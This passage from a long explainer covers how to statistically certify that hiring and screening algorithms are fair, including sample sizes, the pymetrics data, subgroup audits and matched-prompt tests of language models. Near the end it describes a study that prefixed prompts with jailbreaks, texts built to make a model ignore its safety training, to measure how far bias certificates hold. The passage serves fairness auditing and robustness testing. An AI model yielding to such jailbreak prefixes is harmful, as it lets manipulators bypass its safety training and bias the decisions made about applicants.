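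They also found that auditors often calculate the standard error incorrectly. An auditor who adjusts for risk usually fits a regression and treats the variation it doesn't explain as random noise. But a pricing algorithm quotes the same customer the same price every time, so that variation isn't random. In the Illinois data, correcting for this changed standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction. A simple comparison of two selection rates avoids the problem, because the uncertainty comes from which applicants happened to be in the sample. A signer whose evidence comes from a regression should ask how the auditor calculated the standard errors.

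### How many people the test needs

The vendor could have known in advance that 500 people per group were too few. With groups of that size and selection rates around 30%, the 90% interval extends almost 4.8 points on either side of the observed gap. A tool that selected 150 people from group A would pass if it selected 149 from group B, but not if it selected 148. Even a tool with no true gap would pass less than one time in ten.

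The chance that a tool within the tolerance passes is the test's power, and testers usually aim for at least 80%. If both groups truly have the selection rate p, and the tolerance is t, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / t²

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false pass. The figure 1.282 comes from the 20% risk of a false failure, split equally between the two directions. For a selection rate of 30%, the top of the fraction is about 3.6, which gives these sample sizes:

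| Tolerance | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 360 |
| 5 points | 1,440 |
| 2 points | 9,000 |
| 1 point | 36,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.6 million |

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance t, so a tolerance one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many people. As the tolerance approaches zero, the required number grows without limit, so no finite sample can certify a gap of exactly zero. An employer can report the exact gap among this year's applicants, but those applicants are only a sample of the people the certificate covers.

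The table also assumes that the tool has no gap, which is the easiest case. In Huang and Hooker's formula, the sample size depends on the distance between the true gap and the tolerance. To have an 80% chance of passing with a five-point tolerance, the vendor needs about 2,800 people per group if the screening tool's true gap is two points, and about 25,000 per group if it is four.

Reversing the burden of proof is hard on small employers. A firm with 80 applicants a year may use a fair tool and never be able to prove it. The vendor can combine data from many employers, but the claim then covers the combined population and might not hold for any one employer. Alternatively, the firm can state a wider tolerance or publish the interval without a certificate. It should not keep adding applicants and repeating the test until the tool passes, because each extra attempt is another chance to pass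 by luck. Some small firms will be unable to get a certificate, but without the reversed burden, having a small sample would make a certificate easier to get.

### Errors that a larger sample does not fix

All these calculations assume that the sample is random and that the auditor has correctly described what a fair result looks like. If that description is wrong, a larger sample can make a wrong conclusion more likely. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulated fair decisions about people in cities, where favourable decisions clustered in some areas for harmless reasons. An auditor who ignored the clustering wrongly flagged 11% of the fair cities with samples of 400, and 21% with samples of 1,600. When the auditor's description included the clustering, the figure stayed near 5%. In hiring, an auditor who pooled all the jobs could make the same mistake if group A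 applied more often for jobs with many vacancies.

The software that runs a model can also change the verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic, and checked whether their pass or fail verdicts against a limit of 0.05 changed. Six of the 17 verdicts whose 95% interval contained the limit changed, and none of the other 43 did. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and some of the verdicts used the same records, so the exact proportions may not carry over to other models. A signer should still record the numerical settings as part of the system version and be wary of a tool that barely passes.

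### Who sets the tolerance

With a tolerance of seven points instead of five, the vendor's existing data would pass, since the interval from −2.7 to 6.7 lies within seven points of zero. An auditor therefore has to set the tolerance before seeing the data. Huang and Hooker want auditors to fix every choice of this kind in advance, because choosing a tolerance afterwards invalidates the stated error rate.

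A margin set in advance can still be unreasonable. In drug trials, according to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, the margin is a judgement about which differences matter, and patients and doctors may disagree with the trial's designer. The margin should at least be smaller than the smallest plausible benefit of the standard treatment over a placebo, so that a new drug can't pass if it is no better than a placebo. Hiring has no placebo, and the closest substitute is probably the disparity in the process that the tool replaces, which Know-Center already wants developers to report. That disparity should serve only as an upper limit, since an employer whose managers used to produce a 12-point gap shouldn't get credit for a tool that produces an 11-point gap.

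In practice, whoever pays for the audit often sets the tolerance. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the organisation commissioning the audit does so. That may be fine for a regulator, but a vendor that commissions its own audit has a strong incentive to choose a generous tolerance. The buyer should set the tolerance, or at least agree to it, before the test.

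Biswas and colleagues also base their verdict only on the estimated gap, without an interval. Their rule would count the screening tool as fair because its estimated gap of two points is below the five-point tolerance. The rule would also pass many tools whose true gap exceeds the tolerance. For example, a tool with true selection rates of 30% and 24%, a gap of six points, would pass about 36% of the time with 500 people per group.

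Regulators could remove some of the discretion. Huang and Hooker report that a draft insurance regulation in Colorado uses a price gap of 5%, and they show how to turn that figure and the four-fifths rule into equivalence tests. To pass the test for the four-fifths rule, the 90% interval for the impact ratio has to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. The screening tool's ratio of 0.93 has an interval of about 0.79 to 1.10, so the tool narrowly fails. The vendor can say that the tool met the four-fifths rule in this sample, but can't say with 95% confidence that it meets the rule in general.

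### Permutation tests

The calculations so far rely on the bell curve, which works well for selection rates in samples of this size. For measures that have no simple formula, auditors use other methods, such as the permutation test. The auditor shuffles the group labels at random, recalculates the gap, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. With the screening tool's data, a little over half of the shuffles would produce a gap that large.

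Shuffling can produce too many false positives when the groups differ in other ways. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, simulated a tool with the same 10% false negative rate in two groups of 200 people. About 160 people were suitable in one group and about 40 in the other. The tool was fair by this measure, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected the hypothesis of fairness 5% of the time, but the simple permutation test rejected it 12% of the time.

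This happens because shuffling spreads the suitable people evenly, about 100 to each group. A false negative rate based on 40 people varies much more than one based on 100, so chance tends to produce larger gaps between the real groups than between the shuffled ones. DiCiccio and colleagues correct for this by dividing every gap, real or shuffled, by its own standard error, which lowered the false alarm rate to 4.9%. They also tested FairTest, an open-source auditing package that did not make this correction. In an example they constructed with no correlation between age and the model's errors, FairTest reported one 75% of the time.

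Tests also differ in how easily they detect a real gap. *FairTree* (2026) proposes another kind of test and compares it in simulations with a permutation test, which almost never found moderate differences between groups that the new test often found. A vendor who only has to avoid a significant result therefore benefits from choosing a weak test. An equivalence test reverses this incentive, because a less precise method makes it harder for the vendor to pass.

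### Empirical-likelihood certificates

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* offers another way to build confidence intervals without assuming that the underlying data follow a bell curve. Every record starts with the same weight. The auditor picks a possible value for the disparity, such as zero, and finds the smallest change in the weights that would make the disparity in the weighted data equal that value. The interval includes the values that require only a small change, because those are compatible with the data.

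In simulations with 2,000 records and two groups, the intervals were meant to contain the true values 95% of the time and did so 94.8% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a common alternative that draws many new samples from the existing records, did so 90% of the time. A closely related version of the method was also thousands of times faster than the bootstrap.

The procedure still certifies any model whose interval contains zero, so it would certify the screening tool even though a gap of seven points remains possible.

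The intervals are useful, and an auditor could compare them with a tolerance instead of with zero. Among 2,174 Black and white defendants with COMPAS scores of five or more, the researchers' 90% interval put the predictive value between 2.2 and 5.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants. The procedure certifies this as unfair because the interval excludes zero. With a five-point tolerance, which falls inside the interval, the result would be insufficient information.

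But that interval is probably too narrow, because the method estimates the rate for white defendants from the data and then treats it as exact. A later paper by Tang and colleagues, who include three of the same four researchers, requires any error in the comparison figure to be negligible. That error isn't negligible when the two groups are similar in size. In the screening example, treating group B's 28% as exact would shrink the standard error from 2.87 to 2.05 points.

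### Auditing with fewer queries

Some auditors don't have the company's records and can see only the model's inputs and outputs. In this kind of audit, called a black-box audit, each query may cost money. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how to measure a gap in selection rates with as few queries as possible. Random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error, the same pattern as in the sample-size table. An active auditor instead chooses each query based on the answers so far. They keep track of every candidate model that would have given the same answers, and stop when all of them have nearly the same gap.

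Such an audit can also protect against a company that changes its model afterwards. Yan and Zhang imagine an auditor who queries a random half of the people in a group and estimates the gap accurately. The company could then switch to a model that gives the same answers for those people but treats the other half differently, which could change the gap by up to 50 points. If the auditor instead chooses queries so that all the models consistent with the answers have nearly the same gap, the company can't change the gap much by switching between those models. But the auditor must know which family of models the company uses, and finding the best queries takes an impractical amount of computation.

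*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to large language models. Its method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), measures the gap between groups in AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. BAFA trains two small stand-in models to closely reproduce the scores seen so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two values. BAFA then queries the real model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, retrains them, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

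Hartmann and colleagues tested this on about 50,000 online comments from the CivilComments dataset, using a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased. BAFA needed 144 queries on average to reduce the error to 0.02, while random sampling within each group needed 5,956. The advantage was smaller in a more realistic test, in which OpenAI's commercial language model GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from short biographies. BAFA needed 340 queries in that test, compared with 1,748 for random sampling, and it did worse than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries.

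The researchers could tell when the error became small because they knew the true gap. An auditor in the field has only BAFA's range. That range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time on the comments but less often on the biographies, where the small stand-ins differed greatly from the model under audit. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the range in such cases as a practical guide rather than a guarantee. An error of 0.02 is also large for the biographies, since the true gap there was only about 0.02 to 0.045.

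They are cautious about certificates too. They accept that BAFA's range is "a kind of certificate", but only for one measure, on one dataset, at one moment and under the method's assumptions. A model can satisfy the measure and still cause serious harm that the measure misses. They would prefer auditors to report the range of uncertainty rather than just a pass or fail, and they worry that companies will audit only the measures they do well on.

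Active auditing saves queries, but it does not reduce the number of people the auditor needs data on. Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor already knows the makeup of the population, and BAFA starts with tens of thousands of texts for which the auditor knows both the group and the correct answer. Employers often don't even know which group each applicant belongs to. If the screening tool's vendor has records for only 1,000 people, the auditor can easily run the tool on all of them, but the 95% interval is still −3.6 to 7.6 points.

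## Checking many groups at once

The vendor's claim compares group A with group B across all the customer-service jobs together. Even if a larger sample showed that the overall gap was under five points, the tool could still treat applicants for particular jobs very unequally. Suppose half of each group applied to answer phones and the other half to answer written messages:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
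|---|---|---|---|
| Phone jobs | 100 of 250 (40%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Messaging jobs | 50 of 250 (20%) | 90 of 250 (36%) | 0.56 |
| All jobs | 150 of 500 (30%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 0.93 |

The tool disadvantages group B for phone jobs and group A for messaging jobs, and the two disparities almost cancel in the total. An average can also dilute a disparity. If a tool treats the groups equally for nine jobs and very unequally for the tenth, the pooled figures will look nearly fair.

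### The pymetrics data

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

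In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company supplied the data but could not veto the results.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Asian applicants (53.3%) and Hispanic applicants (56.8%) also passed. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because the federal guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

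| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications that went to positions in the corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

At the positions in the corrected count, pymetrics would have recommended about 40,800 more applications from Black and Asian people if it had recommended them at the same rate as those from the most successful group.

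Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, uses the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs to explain why the pooled figures looked fair. In the pymetrics data, dilution was probably more important than this kind of cancellation, since very few positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. Grouping the positions into broad occupations did not reveal the problem either, since only architecture and engineering had a ratio below 0.8 for any racial group.

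The researchers also looked at combinations of race and gender. Only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. The figure for Black men was 35%. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because the impact ratio compares each group with the most successful one. When an auditor divides applicants into more, smaller groups, the top group's high rate is more likely to be due to chance.

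### Why earlier reviews of pymetrics found no problem

The company's own researchers had pooled all the applications and reported that no group's selection rate was low enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled the applications.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports an outside audit of pymetrics, conducted in the summer of 2020, that also reached a favourable verdict. The company paid for the study, and four of the eight authors worked there. The company said it tested each new model against the four-fifths rule and retrained it until it passed. According to the auditors' web page *Algorithm Audits*, their main question was whether the source code really did this. They read the code and confirmed that it ran the test correctly for seven groups (five racial and ethnic groups and two genders), as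 reported in the *pymetrics audit result whitepaper*. They also published their contract and budget. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to stated qualifications.

The audit and the later study do not contradict each other. Wilson and colleagues inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them to avoid adverse impact during training. The later study covers 555 models and uses data from actual applicants, who may differ from the people in the company's test data. Retraining a model until it passes also creates several chances to pass by luck, and a model that passes by luck will tend to show more adverse impact among new applicants. Neither study shows how much each explanation contributed, but a buyer would have been wrong to treat the audit result as a finding about real applicants.

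The later study also has limits. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out many positions and expect that they undercounted the harm. The missing answers could also distort the rates in either direction if people who report their race differ from those who don't. The data end in 2022, a few months after another company bought pymetrics, and don't cover newer models or tools that read résumés. Many applicants were outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule serves only as a benchmark. The researchers also had no independent measure of who could do the jobs well, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

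Still, the study strongly supports testing each position separately, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend to regulators and auditors. However, the official example for New York City's audit law appears to combine positions.

### False alarms and how to correct for them

An auditor who tests hundreds of positions will find some disparities by chance. At the 5% significance level, each fair position has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 fair positions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and with 772 the auditor should expect about 39 false alarms.

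The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real disparities. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues used, is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. It has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
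2. Give each one a limit. With m tests, the limit is 0.05 × 1/m for the smallest p-value, 0.05 × 2/m for the second smallest, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is no higher than its limit, and flag that position and every position before it.

Suppose an auditor tests ten positions:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
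| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Flag | Flag | |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Flag | Flag | |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | Flag | | |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | Flag | | |
| 7–10 | 0.20 or more | 0.035–0.050 | | | |

In the pymetrics data, the correction removed 40 of the 46 flags for Hispanic applicants but only 54 of the 136 for Black applicants. The two groups were similar in size, so chance could explain most of the flags for Hispanic applicants but not most of those for Black applicants.

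The correction can also remove real disparities. If the tests had their stated error rate, no more than about 39 of the 136 flags for Black applicants should have been false. That leaves at least about 97 real disparities, but only 82 flags remained after the correction. This is a rough estimate, because each test compared a group with whichever group did best at that position, which raises the error rate.

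Position 5 in the table has a p-value of 0.03, which would have counted as significant if its employer had tested that position alone. It went unflagged only because the auditor also tested nine others. An employer shouldn't avoid scrutiny just because its vendor has many other clients. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. Those results are better for deciding where to look next, although the corrected count gives a better estimate of how common adverse impact is.

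For a certificate, correcting significance tests for multiple comparisons is a mistake, because it makes a tool more likely to pass. The signer should use equivalence tests instead. These need no correction if the certificate requires every group on a fixed list to pass. A group whose disparity exceeds the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the whole list has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake. But fair tools will often fail. If ten groups each have an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that all ten pass is 11%.

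Someone who certifies only the groups that pass, and doesn't mention the others, needs to correct for multiple testing, because each extra group tested is another chance to issue a false certificate.

### How many subgroups there are

A certificate that covers race and sex separately may miss a subgroup such as Black women over 40. Suppose the employer records ten yes/no traits for each applicant. A subgroup's definition can include a "yes" for a given trait, include a "no", or leave the trait out. Three options for each of ten traits give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The combination that leaves out every trait covers all applicants, so there are 59,048 subgroups.

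Most of the subgroups will be tiny. If each of ten traits splits the applicants evenly and independently, a sample of 1,000 contains about 125 people in a subgroup defined by three traits, 31 in one defined by five, and one in a subgroup defined by all ten. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the point at which the uncertainty about a subgroup's disparity exceeds the disparity. Beyond that point, a developer who tries to equalise the subgroups is mostly fitting the model to noise.

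The size of the subgroups matters more than the number of tests. With a tolerance of five percentage points and selection rates around 30%, a single comparison needs about 1,440 people per group. A Bonferroni correction for all 59,048 subgroups raises this to about 6,200. A large vendor might have records for millions of people, but it will not have 6,200 in every subgroup.

### Fairness gerrymandering

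A tool can treat every single trait fairly and still treat the combinations as unfairly as possible. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided equally by race and sex, and a model that selects only Black men and white women. The selection rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
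| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, and then Black people with white people, can find no disparity even when there is one between combinations of these traits, such as between Black women and white men. This is called "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can happen without anyone intending it. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 study found that common methods for making models fairer often equalised results for single traits but left substantial disparities between combinations of traits.

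An auditor can't demand fairness for every conceivable subgroup. The people a tool wrongly rejects are themselves a subgroup, and its error rate is 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that an auditor can define from protected traits by a fairly simple rule. They also give larger subgroups more weight. A model meets their standard for selection rates if, for every subgroup,

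(subgroup's share of the population) × (gap between its selection rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

where γ is a limit that the auditor chooses. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their selection rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the left side is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. With γ = 0.01, the model clearly fails.

The weighting makes the standard possible to test, because the auditor no longer needs a precise estimate for every tiny subgroup. But it also allows severe harm to small subgroups. With the same γ, a model could pass even if its selection rate for a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population were 50 points below the overall rate. A certificate that uses this standard should state the largest gap it permits for subgroups of different sizes.

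### Why a complete search is hard

A computer can easily check 59,048 subgroups one by one. With 30 traits there are about 206 trillion, and the auditor needs a shortcut.

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair subgroup is essentially the same problem as learning to predict the tool's decisions from people's protected traits. If a large enough subgroup has an unusually low selection rate, membership of that subgroup helps to predict who will be rejected. Conversely, if the tool selects half of all applicants and a simple rule predicts its decisions better than chance, either the people who satisfy the rule or the people who don't must have an unusual selection rate. Computer scientists call this prediction problem weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve it in a reasonable time on every dataset, even if the subgroups are simple combinations of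 yes/no traits.

Huang and Juba (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that the problem remains hard for even simpler subgroups. Each subgroup contains everyone whose weighted sum of traits is above zero, and the traits follow independent bell curves. No efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a subgroup whose size-weighted disparity is even a small fraction of the largest such disparity.

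This proof assumes that Learning With Errors, the problem of detecting a hidden pattern in equations with small random errors, is hard to solve. Some modern encryption relies on the same assumption. Anthropic recently found a quantum algorithm for certain versions of the problem that have extra algebraic structure, but Huang and Juba use the version without that structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream encryption systems based on the unstructured version, with either ordinary or quantum computers. The assumption therefore still looks sound.

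These results concern the worst case, and real data may be much easier to search. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search for unfair subgroups in a dataset on crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes. This worked well enough to train models with approximately equal false positive rates across the subgroups they could search. Such shortcuts are valuable in an audit, because an unfair subgroup they find is real if fresh data confirm it. They are much less useful for a certificate, because an unfair subgroup may still exist when a shortcut finds none.

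### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

The most practical answer is to fix a list of subgroups in advance and calculate a margin of error for each, wide enough that all the margins are likely to be correct together. Cherian and Candès do this with the bootstrap:

1. Estimate the disparity for every subgroup on the list.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the records, allowing repeats, and estimate every disparity again.
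3. For each subgroup, calculate how far the new estimate is from the original one, with an adjustment for the subgroup's size. Keep only the largest of these deviations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and find the value t* that the largest deviation exceeds in only 5% of the rounds.
5. Use t* to set the margin of error for every subgroup.

The lower bound on the disparity of a subgroup G is then

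estimated disparity − t* × s(G) / P(G)²

where P(G) is the subgroup's share of the records and s(G) is the adjustment for size. Upper bounds work in the same way. Because t* comes from the largest deviation in each round, there is about a 95% chance that every bound on the list is correct. The auditor can therefore look at the results first and then choose which subgroups to discuss, without invalidating the bounds. The method also takes account of overlap. An unusual sample of Black women affects the estimates for women and for Black people too, so these are not separate chances of error. The Bonferroni correction ignores this and is usually stricter than it needs to be.

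The adjustment for size keeps the smallest subgroups from spoiling the results for all the others. An estimate based on five people varies so much that, without the adjustment, it would almost always have the largest deviation. Cherian and Candès choose s(G) so that, above a threshold such as 1% of the records, the margin is proportional to 1/√P(G), as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below the threshold, it is proportional to 1/P(G)². A subgroup with 0.1% of the records then has a margin 100 times as wide as one with 1%, so it has almost no chance of being certified.

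Cherian and Candès use a stricter error standard for certifying subgroups than for flagging them. When they certify subgroups, they limit the chance of even one false certificate. When they flag subgroups for a disparity above the tolerance, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and accept that a small share of the flags will be wrong. If a subgroup gets neither a certificate nor a flag, the data are insufficient to decide.

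One audit applied this method to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, using records on 6,781 people and subgroups defined by race, sex and age. It looked for subgroups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. The method flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25. The well-known disparity for Black defendants was concentrated among the younger ones, and young defendants in general also had high false positive rates.

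The results for predictive value show that a certificate for a whole group may not extend to every subgroup. Cherian and Candès had certified that a "high risk" label was at least as reliable for Black defendants overall as for white defendants. When they calculated bounds for all the subgroups together, they could confirm this for several subgroups of Black defendants, but not all. They also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 as groups for whom the label was less reliable than average.

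The guarantee is exact only for very large samples. In one simulation, all the bounds should have been correct at once 90% of the time, but they were in only 81% of runs with 200 records and 88% with 1,600. Because step 3 requires finding the largest deviation on the whole list, the method normally can't handle a list of trillions of subgroups.

The vendor of the screening tool could use this method to improve its claim. It would list every job and subgroup the certificate is meant to cover, rather than only groups A and B, and report which ones it certified, which it flagged, and which had too little data. A buyer could then see, for example, that the certificate covers women over 40 but not disabled women over 40.

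### Multi-group audits with limited queries

An auditor without access to the company's records has to query the model, and checking more groups takes more queries. If the auditor estimates each group's selection rate separately, the number of queries is roughly proportional to k/ε², where k is the number of groups and ε is the acceptable error.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) try to reduce this number. Their auditor asks about one person from each group at a time, and the company reveals only how its decisions on those people differ. The auditor skips any question whose answer follows from earlier replies.

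They also proved that, to learn the pattern of differences between groups with error ε, any such auditor needs, in the worst case, a number of queries at least proportional to the smaller of 1/ε and what they call the multi-star number. The multi-star number counts the situations that could each contain a difference that no other query would reveal. If a model might be unfair in any one of 50 unrelated situations, the auditor has to ask about most of them. This limit applies to learning the whole pattern. Estimating only the largest gap requires less information, so some audits may need fewer queries.

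A dishonest company can force an auditor to ask more questions by falsifying some of its replies. Ajarra and Basu's auditor asks about several similar sets of people and accepts the most common answer. In a test on COMPAS data, the simulated company could falsify replies with a probability of up to 40%, and the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The method works only if the model treats similar people alike and the company falsifies fewer than half of its replies. Their tests on real datasets covered only two to four groups, far fewer than the thousands of subgroups that ten traits produce.

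Better queries also can't enlarge a subgroup that has only eight members. For some tools, however, an auditor can write applications instead of waiting for real ones, varying only the detail that indicates the applicant's group.

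## Testing language models with matched prompts

Matched prompts are inputs to a language model that are identical except for a sign of group membership. Economists have long tested human employers in a similar way, by sending out matching résumés under different names. Suppose the screening tool is a language model whose instructions tell it to read an application and answer "interview" or "reject". An auditor can test it as follows:

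1. Take an application for one of the jobs and remove anything that indicates the applicant's group.
2. Make two copies. Add a sign of group A to one and a sign of group B to the other, such as a first name that is common in that group.
3. Send each copy to the tool separately, with the employer's usual instructions and settings.
4. Compare the two decisions.
5. Repeat with many different applications.

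Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the auditor may need to send each version of a prompt several times to see how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 pairs and gets these results:

| | B version selected | B version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A version selected | 260 | 40 |
| A version rejected | 15 | 685 |

The two decisions differ in 55 pairs, which is a flip rate of 5.5%. The tool selected 30% of the A versions and 27.5% of the B versions, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. Only the 55 pairs with different decisions contribute to this gap, and its standard error is

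√(40 + 15 − (40 − 15)² / 1,000) / 1,000

or about 0.74 points. The 90% interval therefore runs from about 1.3 to 3.7 points. The gap is real, but it is within the vendor's tolerance of five points, so the tool passes the equivalence test. If the same selection rates came from two separate groups of 1,000 real applicants, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 5.8 points and the tool would not pass.

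Matched prompts also let an auditor test for bias without knowing any real applicant's race or sex, and write as many applications from Black women over 40 as the test requires.

Matched prompts test only for disparate treatment. Suppose the tool rejects people with long career breaks, and more women than men have them. Both versions of an application contain the same break, so the tool will treat them alike and pass the test, even if it rejects a far larger share of women than men among real applicants. A vendor who has tested matched prompts still has to compare selection rates among real applicants.

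### What a perfect result proves

No auditor can try every prompt. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at roughly 1 followed by 10,000 zeros. An auditor therefore has to choose a distribution of prompts, meaning a procedure that generates them at random, and the result holds only for that distribution.

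Even within the distribution, a perfect result leaves some doubt. Suppose the tool's decision depends on the sign of group membership in a share p of all pairs. The chance that a random pair shows no difference is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent pairs all show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

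With 3,000 pairs and no differing decision, the upper limit on the rate of differing decisions is about 0.1%. If the employer processes a million applications, the result is still compatible with about 1,000 cases in which the applicant's group would have changed the decision.

| Pairs tested, none differing | 95% upper limit | Affected cases in a million at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
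| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

As with gaps in selection rates, no finite sample can certify a value of exactly zero. One differing pair among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The pairs must also be independent. A vendor could produce 3,000 pairs by putting 100 pairs of names on each of 30 applications. If the tool's response depends mostly on the application, the vendor has effectively tested only about 30 cases, and the upper limit is closer to 10%. The auditor must draw the pairs at random, so the formula does not apply to queries that an active method such as BAFA selects.

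### Statistical certificates for language models

Chaudhary and colleagues turned this kind of sampling into a formal certificate. The user supplies a distribution of matched prompts and a bias detector. The detector is a program that checks whether the model's answers to a set of matched prompts show bias. The certificate bounds the probability that the answers to a randomly drawn set are unbiased.

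One experiment used 250 partial sentences about professions, such as "Desktop automation refers to software programming". Each sentence was the basis for two prompts asking the model to complete it, one about a man and one about a woman. Both prompts began with the same random text, called a prefix. Some prefixes were random tokens. Others were mixtures of jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, with some words randomly changed. A third kind was a jailbreak altered inside the model's numerical representation of the text, which is possible only with models whose internals are open.

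For each sentence and each kind of prefix, the researchers drew 50 prefixes, counted how often the detector found no bias, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate. This interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, so it remains valid for rates close to 0% or 100%. Even if the detector finds no bias in all 50 results, the lower end of the interval is only about 93% (the value of p for which p⁵⁰ = 0.025), so 50 samples cannot certify a higher rate of unbiased results.

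These are the results for some of the models, averaged over the 250 sentences:

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Interval with random tokens | Interval with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

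Mistral 7B had a perfect score on the plain prompts and the worst score of the five models with jailbreaks. Developers have since replaced these models, but a figure such as "99% unbiased" is still uninformative unless the developer states which prompts it refers to. Most job applicants will not send jailbreaks, so the jailbreak scores in the last column are more useful for judging resistance to manipulation than for predicting ordinary decisions.

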